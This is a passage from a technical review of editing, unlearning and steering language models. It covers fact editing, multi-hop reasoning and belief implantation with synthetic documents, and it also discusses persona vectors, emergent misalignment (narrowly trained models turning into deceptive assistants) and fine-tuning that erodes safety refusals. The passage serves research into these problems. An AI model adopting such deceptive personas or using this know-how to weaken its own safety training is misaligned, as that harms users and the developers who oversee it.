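Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where the model's internal vectors carry a fact, which need not be the best place to edit it. Tracing did help to identify the right token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens. Some editing methods still use tracing to choose layers too. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and descriptions of rules to layers 2–4 of GPT-J and particular instances of the rules to layers 13–15, and applied a separate update to each group of layers.

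Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argued that causal tracing tends to pick out components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, and that edits should instead target the earlier MLPs that look the fact up. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they located these MLPs by training probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer, then choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

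Guo and colleagues fine-tuned either the lookup MLPs or an equal number of parameters chosen by tracing, so that the model assigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. They averaged the results over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, models with lookup edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at any other location. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the facts the edits were meant to remove when tracing had guided the edits, and about 20% after lookup edits.

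These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mostly tested whether an edit changed the answer to the prompt used for editing. Editing nearly any layer is enough to change that answer. Location seems to matter more when the new answer has to hold in another format, or when the old one must be hard to recover.

The evidence for this is narrower than the headline figures suggest. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player, editing most locations worked about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the small groups of athletes, because in the other tasks the old facts came back too easily or not at all, wherever the edit was made. Finding the lookup MLPs also took manual analysis for each dataset, which would be difficult for a subject as broad as virology.

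### AlphaEdit and the unused directions

An editor could also give up on finding the old fact and look for directions that no other fact uses. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made the most literal attempt to confine an edit to such a subspace. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀ = WK₀,

so the layer's output for every preserved key stays exactly the same. AlphaEdit constructs such a change as follows:

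1. Collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvalue is the total squared strength of the preserved keys along that direction, so an eigenvalue of zero means that none of them uses it.
3. Put the directions with zero eigenvalues in a matrix Û and form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Because no preserved key has any part along these directions, PK₀ = 0.
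4. Replace Δ with ΔP. Then ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ.

The unused directions are called the null space. If the row is again (2, 0) and every preserved key lies along the first axis, the edit may change only the second weight. Raising that weight from 0 to 10 gives the new key (1, 1) an output of 12, as in the earlier example, while the output for the preserved key (3, 0) stays at 6.

The protection covers only the sampled keys. If a fact with the key (3, 0.5) were missing from the sample, its output would change from 6 to 11. Later edits are also a problem. The example has only one free direction, so a second edit that needs the second axis has to change the same weight, which disturbs the first edit. AlphaEdit penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits, but a penalty cannot add free directions.

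Real keys also leave no direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. This turns the guarantee into a limit: the squared disturbance, summed over the preserved keys, is at most 0.01 times the squared size of the change. A large enough edit can still do harm. The full method therefore also penalises the size of the change, which gives

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

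where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I comes from the size penalty.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. The scores measure how often the model ranked one of two answers above the other, so a completely broken model would score about 50%.

| Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits | Original | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
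|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new answer | 7.9% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | 10.6% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Keeps the right answer for similar subjects | 89.5% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods here, though MEMIT came within about a point of it on the first two measures on GPT-J. The last row shows that accuracy on similar subjects fell by more than 20 points, even though the projection was supposed to leave existing knowledge unchanged.

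### What the projection contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues reported in *FisherEdit* (October 2026) that the projection does very little. In Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix and left most changes as they were. Switching the projection off hardly affected any of the three scores across most of the size penalties they tried, but changing the strength of the penalty could make the edits collapse or recover.

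When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the projection P removed more directions, the edited model did better on similar subjects, but the edits succeeded much less often and carried over less well to rewordings. New facts depend on directions that preserved facts also use. This is evidence against a clean division of the key space, at least in the layers that AlphaEdit edits.

Fang and colleagues had reported that adding the projection to other editing methods improved their scores by 28% on average. The projection may help methods that do not otherwise keep their changes small, but neither study establishes this. Yang and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, which penalises changes to each weight according to how much the model's predictions depend on it. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, it had a small advantage on similar subjects, scoring 75.7% against 73.3% for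 AlphaEdit, with nearly equal success on the edits.

### Damage from repeated edits

Edits that look harmless one at a time can ruin a model as they accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily. ROME's edits kept succeeding until the model suddenly broke down. With MEMIT, a single edit was less likely to disable the model, and the model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, scores on six general language tasks fell towards zero by 2,000 edits with the older methods but stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

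*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, dropping sharply after about 5,000 edits. The edits seriously damaged the model's general ability, even though each concerned one narrow fact.

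Suresh and Hariharan's figures for the edits themselves are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But by 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8%. Editing other facts should not restore thousands of lost edits, so a fault in the test at 5,000 edits is a plausible explanation. They leave the question open.

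Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit does not transfer to every model. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which the editing formula does not account for. It also failed on Phi-3, but the test barely showed a preference for true facts in that model even before editing, so this failure is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. Even where the preference scores matched those in the original study, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the released code or the editing caused this.

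### Letting the edited model write its own answer

Most of these scores come from tests that help the model. In teacher forcing, a common procedure, the tester supplies the correct answer along with the question and checks the model's prediction for each answer token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model's earlier predictions then have no effect on its later ones. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with "Albert" can still get credit for "Röntgen", because the test has already supplied "Wilhelm Conrad".

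Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this kind of help matters. They used editing methods to correct questions that models had answered wrongly, one question at a time, and then let the models answer freely. Across six methods, the average success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, they changed the conditions step by step:

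| Condition added | ROME's success rate |
|---|---|
| Conventional test | 98.5% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% |
| The model builds on its own earlier tokens | 85.1% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

The largest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. Some edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of the drop therefore reflects damaged writing rather than a missing fact, so 55.6% probably understates how often the new fact was present.

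Results were much worse when the models answered freely after repeated edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models tested gave the new answer more than 0.2% of the time, and they could answer almost no unrelated questions. Constrained fine-tuning of a single layer did best, averaging 40.5%, but it also damaged unrelated answers. With GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, unrelated answers stayed intact, but the models gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

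Even a successful edit may not teach a model a new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". The edited models also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on negated prompts like this. The methods also failed when the researchers edited with the negated sentence and tested with the ordinary one. Scores also fell substantially when they asked the models whether the new statement was true or false.

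Methods that edit at the subject's last token fail with negation because the model has not yet read "is" or "is not" when it processes "Darrieux", so the edited layer adds the same vector in both cases. The later layers would have to use the negation to change the answer, but the vector is optimized only to make the model produce "English". The edit may have created a strong link between "Darrieux" and "English" without changing the model's existing knowledge about Darrieux.

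## Whether answers that depend on a fact change when the fact does

If an edit had really taught a model that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, the model would also change its answer when asked which language her parents spoke to her. Correcting a fact requires updating the conclusions that depend on it, and removing a fact requires making sure it can't be inferred from those conclusions. A model that can't name the city where a protected witness lives, but can still name the football club at the end of her street, retains most of the information that the removal was meant to erase.

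### One edit and its consequences

Suppose an editor changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. Some answers should now change and others should not.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the French Republic? | Paris | Lyon |
| Of which country is Lyon the capital? | None | France |
| Which rivers run through the capital of France? | The Seine | The Rhône and the Saône |
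| What is the capital of the country where the abbey of Mont Saint-Michel stands? | Paris | Lyon |
| What currency does France use? | The euro | The euro |
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |

The river question and the abbey question each chain two facts, or "hops", but the new fact comes at a different point. To answer the river question, the model has to use the new fact to get from France to Lyon, then use what it had already learned about Lyon. For the abbey question, it starts from a fact it had already learned, that Mont Saint-Michel is in France, and then uses the new fact. The entity in the middle of the chain, called the bridge entity, is Lyon in the river question and France in the abbey question.

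Editing one fact doesn't always determine which related facts should change. The French president lives in the Élysée Palace in Paris, but if an edit gave France a different capital, the president might live there instead. Researchers therefore test consequences that follow by a fixed rule.

### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built from the public database Wikidata. It has 2,000 edits that add recent facts and 2,000 that replace a true fact with a false one, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The questions cover the kinds in the table, and also check that adding to a list leaves the rest of it unchanged. For example, giving the musician Prince a new brother should not erase his sister. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits the model could repeat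 back, and only questions it had answered correctly before the edit.

Average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. Questions that use another name for the same subject inflated these averages, because every method handled them well. When the researchers edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, it got about 38% of the two-hop questions right, whether the edit changed the first hop or the second. It also kept only 38% of the facts about the same subject that should not have changed.

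In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit, the model gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% of cases it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored 29 points higher on average than ROME did on LLaMA. The model could evidently work out many consequences of the new fact from the prompt that it could not work out from the edited weights.

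Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of two to four facts, each of which GPT-J could recall separately. They changed up to four of the facts. In one case, they made James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moved his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is based. The researchers asked each question in three wordings and gave credit if the model got any of them right.

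| GPT-J | Recalls the edited facts | Answers the chained question | Answers it with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After a fact was edited with ROME, a method that changes a model's weights, the model could recall every fact needed for a multi-step question in 84.6% of cases, but it answered only 7.4% of those questions correctly. Letting it write out its reasoning helped, but accuracy was still only half what it had been before the edit, so the difficulty of combining facts without writing out the steps explains only part of the failure.

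*DeepEdit* (2024) found that an edit for one question in the benchmark sometimes contradicts the right answer to another. This is a problem when an experimenter makes all the edits at once, but it does not affect the scores above, because Zhong and colleagues edited the original model separately for each case.

### How a model chains two facts without writing

How an unedited model works through a chain of facts in one pass helps explain why edits don't change the answers that depend on them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied internal vectors into a second prompt that leads a model to describe whatever a vector represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, the vector at "Imagine" first yielded "John Lennon" at about layer 8 of 40, on average. The vector at the end of the prompt first yielded "Yoko Ono"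 at about layer 17. In between, attention carried information about Lennon from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt.

Because of this order, if the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity, such as Lennon, appeared at about layer 9 when the model answered correctly and at about layer 12 when it did not. Biran and colleagues then took a vector from a late layer and reran the prompt with that vector inserted at an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to work out the answer. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. These percentages are upper estimates of how often lateness caused the failure, because a model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs and some of them may have worked by luck.

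The same order explains one kind of failed edit. ROME and its successors change what the model retrieves as it processes the subject's name. The name "France" does not appear in the abbey question, and by the time the model has identified France as the abbey's country, its computation has already passed the early layers that hold the edit. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested AlphaEdit on such questions, and the edited models answered only 2% to 12% of them correctly.

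A model may also answer a two-hop question without combining two facts. Many web pages call the Seine the river of the French capital, so a model could store that answer as a single fact, and changing which city it treats as the capital would not alter it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes it as unclear whether models split such questions into steps or represent the combined relation directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the entity linking them was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. How much correcting a fact changes the answers that rely on it probably depends heavily on the kind of fact.

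### Facts learned in separate documents

Invented facts avoid this problem, because no web page can have combined them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional couples. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?) with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

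The models recalled the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they answered directly. One possible explanation is that a model recalls the first fact in too late a layer to look up the second. Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the facts about marriages into the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the facts about birthplaces into the next 12. Performance stayed close to chance, so late recall can't be the whole explanation.

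The models combined two invented facts when both were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also sometimes succeeded when only one fact was invented. For instance, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the real entity.

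Balesni and colleagues suggest that the two hops need the bridge entity in different forms. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", but looking up Hay's birthplace requires the internal state the model has after reading that word, which may be quite different. Written reasoning converts one form into the other, because the model writes the name and then reads it.

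Later studies trace part of the problem to pretraining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found that models that recalled 97% of single facts still failed to combine them. Adding questions that required combining facts to the pretraining data helped with new questions about the same people, but never with people who had not appeared in any such question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues) found that the training data needed for a chain of k facts grows exponentially with k, while the number of layers needed grows linearly.

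In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. They used only chains in which the model knew every fact.

| Facts in the chain | Facts only in the weights | Facts in the prompt, under invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | – | at least 94% |
| 4 or more | at most 12% | falls steeply, to 29% or less at six facts |

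Among the strongest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that chain four or five facts, including fairly obscure ones, without writing any reasoning. Smaller models do poorly even when the prompt contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could barely answer a simple two-hop question about birth years given in the prompt.

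### Storing a fact in the form that later layers read

Shi's experiments support the idea that the bridge entity takes the wrong form. Shi fine-tuned three models on single changed facts, and the models then recalled those facts 97% to 100% of the time. Shi also asked them 213 questions like the one about the rivers, where the answer is something the model already knew about the new entity. One of the comparison methods, CaKE, adds practice questions written by another language model.

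| Accuracy on the 213 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE (Shi's method) | 71% | 62% | 63% |

A quarter to a half of the wrong answers after fine-tuning or CaKE named the new bridge entity. In the example, the model would answer "Lyon" when asked for the rivers. Shi then looked at the internal vector at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the capital of France". After fine-tuning, this vector at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions. The model had learned to output the new answer, but the layers that perform the second lookup usually still received a vector closer to the old entity.

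Shi restored much of the reasoning by replacing that one vector with the one the original model produces when it processes the new entity's name. This raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to 54–55% on one form of the questions. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Because the inserted vector was not trained to have an effect, the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are less of a concern here.

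LEGIBLE builds the repair into training by minimising

L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep), with L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

L_LM is the ordinary loss on sentences that state the new fact. The vector h is the edited model's state at the end of "the capital of France", and e is the original model's state at "Lyon" in the sentence "This is about Lyon", both at the same layer. L_keep penalises any change in the model's state at the end of the same phrase for other subjects, such as "the capital of Spain". On Qwen2.5-7B, the typical value of the ratio in L_read at the test questions was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.16 after LEGIBLE.

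The edited models even chained new facts better than the original models chained their own. Both scores are somewhat inflated because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. The advantage remained when Shi also rejected answers that mentioned the bridge or the old answer, with LEGIBLE scoring 45% to 53% and the original models 30% to 37%.

LEGIBLE edits also damaged similar facts. After an edit, the models correctly answered only 46% to 66% of the questions they had previously got right about other subjects with the same relation, such as other countries' capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning was worse, at 26% to 42%. AlphaEdit preserved 93% or more of these answers. Models edited with it answered 46% to 53% of the 213 questions, but failed almost completely when the question did not name the subject. None of these methods changes every answer that depends on a fact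 while leaving all other answers intact.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Another way to make a fact reach its consequences is to train the model on many documents from an imaginary world in which the fact is true. A language model writes the documents, which include news articles, textbook passages and scripts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with prompting and with mechanistic edits like those in the previous section. The comparison has three parts:

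- Generality: whether the model uses the new fact in questions several logical steps away.
- Robustness: whether it keeps to the fact when a user disputes it or asks the model to check its own answer.
- Internal representation: whether a linear probe for truth treats the new fact like one that the model learned in pretraining.

Mechanistic edits and prompting produced shallow changes. Synthetic documents often produced something that behaved much like ordinary knowledge, but facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world stayed brittle and looked different inside the model. The documents worked best when they agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. Making them more realistic or attributing them to more credible sources mattered much less.

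Some of this generality may come from documents that already contain the answers. If a generated travel guide describes the view over the Rhône from the French parliament, the model doesn't have to deduce which river runs through the capital. Shi found that CaKE's gains came entirely from questions whose answers were already in its training text. Asking questions several steps removed from the documents makes this overlap less likely but does not rule it out.

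A fact that deliberately influences answers to many kinds of question is also hard to isolate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models that learn from synthetic documents to accept whatever facts appear in a tagged part of the prompt, so deleting the tag should remove the fact. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the fact, but under repeated challenge the models abandoned the fact more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

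### New facts that colour unrelated answers

Training on a new fact can also change unrelated answers. For example, a model trained on a story about a town where ripe bananas are purple might afterwards describe sand and human skin as purple too. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls this effect priming and measures it with 1,320 varied texts. The lower the probability the model gave a text's key word before training, the more the word tended to appear in unrelated answers afterwards. A developer can therefore estimate the risk of priming before training on a text.

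Two changes to training reduced priming by 50% to 95% while still letting the model learn the new information. One rewrites the text so that more expected words lead up to the surprising one. The other discards part of each weight update. The second result suggests that the weight changes that store a fact are at least partly separable from those that spread it, which is encouraging for isolation.

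Edits to facts also affect other facts, sometimes about distant subjects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts which facts an edit will disturb from how much the model's internal representations of them overlap. Across several models and editing methods, its predictions correlated with the observed disturbance 62% more strongly, on average, than those of an earlier measure. It covers 11,427 facts, which gives an editor a list of facts to check beyond those closely related to the edited subject.

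### Deducing a fact that someone has removed

A model may still be able to deduce an unlearned fact from the facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines deep unlearning to rule this out. Let K be the set of facts the model knows, U the facts an unlearning method removes, and R a set of deduction rules. The method *deeply* unlearns a fact k if k cannot be derived from the remaining facts, K ∖ U, using R. If k is removed but still derivable, the unlearning is only superficial.

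Suppose a model has learned that Ana is Leo's mother, that Paul is Ana's husband, and that Paul is Leo's father. Removing only the last fact is superficial, because the first two imply it under the rule that a mother's husband is the child's father. Deep unlearning must also remove one of those two. If the model has also learned that Mia is Leo's sister and that Paul is Mia's father, those facts imply the same conclusion, so deep unlearning must remove one of them too. In general, if a fact can be derived in m ways that share no facts, at least m other facts must be removed. Deep unlearning should remove as few of these as possible, because they were not meant to be forgotten.

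The unlearning methods that the 2024 study tested either left the target deducible or removed many unrelated facts along with it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that removing one fact in a chain often leaves the rest usable. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) adds that models hold many facts only weakly, so a test that treats these facts as fully known will overstate how much an unlearning method achieved. The paper's own test accounts for the model's confidence and uses a strong language model as an adversary to try to reconstruct the target from what is left.

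Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, based a method on the definition. They mapped the related facts to which a model assigns high confidence, searched for the paths that lead to the target, and unlearned selected facts along those paths. This made the target much harder to recover than unlearning it alone did, and preserved the model's general usefulness. The result is promising for facts that can be inferred from only a few others. It is less clear that the method would work for the capital of France, which a model could infer from the locations of the parliament, the presidential palace and most of the embassies, and from many sentences in novels.

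Whether a model can deduce a fact also depends on how much reasoning it can do. The open models that Detkov and colleagues tested could rarely chain four facts from memory, so a target four steps away might look safe when the model answers directly. But the same model could reach it by writing out the steps, or a user could paste the intermediate answers back into the prompt. A stronger model with the same facts might get there unaided. Anyone doing deep unlearning therefore has to specify how much reasoning the removal should withstand, and the more it should withstand, the more facts they may have to remove.

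If the model only has to match one that never saw the data, deducing a removed fact from its remaining knowledge is not a failure. The same applies to the inferred facts that natively unlearnable models keep. But that standard offers little protection when the removed fact is a step in making a weapon and the remaining steps are ordinary chemistry, because a model that reasons well enough could work out the missing step. An editor has the best chance of completely isolating arbitrary facts, such as a phone number or a whistleblower's name, because nothing else in the model implies them.

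## Whether a learned behaviour can be confined to a few directions

A habit of flattering the user can affect almost all of a model's answers, whereas a memorised phone number matters to very few. Behaviours are therefore poor candidates for isolation in the strictest sense, in which content has no influence on other answers. They may still be easy to control, because adjusting a model's activations along one direction can often strengthen or weaken a behaviour wherever it appears.

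### Computing a behaviour direction

The usual method is the one Hong and colleagues used for reasoning and recall, a difference of average activations at one layer. For a behaviour, the two groups are replies that show it and replies that don't:

v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent).

Adding the direction v, scaled by a number c, while the model writes strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. Other researchers have found directions that control whether a model refuses a request.

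Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for the others, so the difference v is (2, 0). Subtracting v from a flattering state of (3, 4) gives (1, 4), which removes the flattery and leaves the second entry unchanged. But subtracting v from an unflattering state of (1, 4) gives (−1, 4), which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. v also includes any other difference between the two groups. If the flattering replies were longer and the second entry increased with length, the averages might be (3, 2) and (1, 1). Subtracting v = (2, 1) would then change the length of the replies too.

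Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this method in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making things up) and "evil". Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both sets of instructions. The trait's "persona vector" is the difference between the model's average activations over the two sets of replies.

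### Steering during training and afterwards

Inference-time steering subtracts a persona vector from a finished model as it writes. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector can keep the model from learning the trait, because training changes the weights only as far as the data requires. Suppose fitting the training data requires a reading of 8 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 2. Normally the weights would have to change to supply the missing 6. If the vector supplies it instead, the weights don't need to change along that direction, and the reading should return to 2 once the engineer removes the vector.

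Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. They expected that learning to state unfamiliar facts would make the model more likely to make things up. They then steered against hallucination just strongly enough to return the hallucination score to its original level.

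| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| After fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Steering after training | 37% |
| Steering during training | 79% |

Steering after training also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, the broad academic test, while steering during training preserved it. The model evidently needed the hallucination direction to state most of the facts it had just learned. The facts may still have been in the weights, since a model that has become reluctant to say anything uncertain could decline to answer, and that would count as a miss.

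Steering a finished model does not always reduce accuracy so much. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured MMLU and factual recall under several steering vectors and strengths, and found that accuracy typically changed by less than 5%. The difference may be because Chen and Arditi steered every layer, and strongly enough to cancel a behaviour that fine-tuning had just introduced.

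The effect of steering on general performance also depends on the rule for when to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three rules on Llama-3.3-70B. One rule intervenes on tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. It lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points because neutral text also fell on that side. Another rule kept the score within about 3 points of the original.

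Scores like these are weak evidence about closely related behaviour. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests largely preserved their general abilities and their refusal of harmful requests, but consistently made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a refusal.

### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and they called this emergent misalignment. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* reports the same effect in Qwen3-32B after training on 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers.

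Chen and Arditi write that a model trained on insecure code could learn a narrow lesson, to write code with vulnerabilities, or a broad one, to be the kind of assistant that deceives users. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later found that separate training runs converge on a shared direction for the broad lesson, and that models learn it more easily than the narrow one. This may be because a model has already learned from ordinary text what a malicious character is like, and moving every reply towards that character improves its predictions on all the training examples at once. The narrow lesson also requires a condition that turns the behaviour off outside code, and learning that condition doesn't improve the model's predictions on the training data.

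This is evidence that learned behaviour is not confined by default, because the training examples all concerned one task and training still changed unrelated answers. It also makes control easier if misconduct in many settings depends on one shared direction, because an engineer can weaken all of it by acting on that direction, without listing the settings in advance. However, suppressing the direction would not necessarily remove the narrow skill, so the model might still write insecure code.

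An audit of persona vectors illustrates both points. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy. They then measured how often the models carried out harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B did so 61% of the time after the hallucination data but only 8% of the time after the sycophancy data. Learning to make things up had apparently worn away its refusals. Preventative steering against hallucination reversed much of this:

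| Trained on hallucination data | Harmful requests carried out, no steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector had a much larger effect on harmful compliance than on hallucination, the trait it was supposed to represent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has its own direction. Steering also reduced hallucination much less than in Chen and Arditi's experiment, perhaps because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer.

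Some side effects were undesirable. Steering against sycophancy raised Llama's compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5-14B it left the HarmBench result unchanged, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so testing only general ability would have missed these increases in compliance. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes the smaller changes uncertain.

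### Looking for safety in the weights

Some methods for protecting a model's safety training assume that it occupies its own subspace of the weights. If so, an engineer could let customers fine-tune the model and then filter out any change to that subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

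Ponkshe and colleagues started with the change that alignment training makes to each weight matrix, Δ_A = W_A − W_0, where W_0 comes from the base model and W_A from the aligned one. They took the k strongest directions from the singular value decomposition of Δ_A as the candidate safety subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ, where U holds these directions, projects onto that subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update Δ_T that lay inside the subspace, which gives the weights W_A + PΔ_T. For comparison, they did the same with random subspaces of equal size.

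A safety subspace should preserve the effect of the harmful training much better than the effect of the mathematics training. The table shows results for two of the models when the subspace contained a quarter of the available directions. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Alignment subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
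| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
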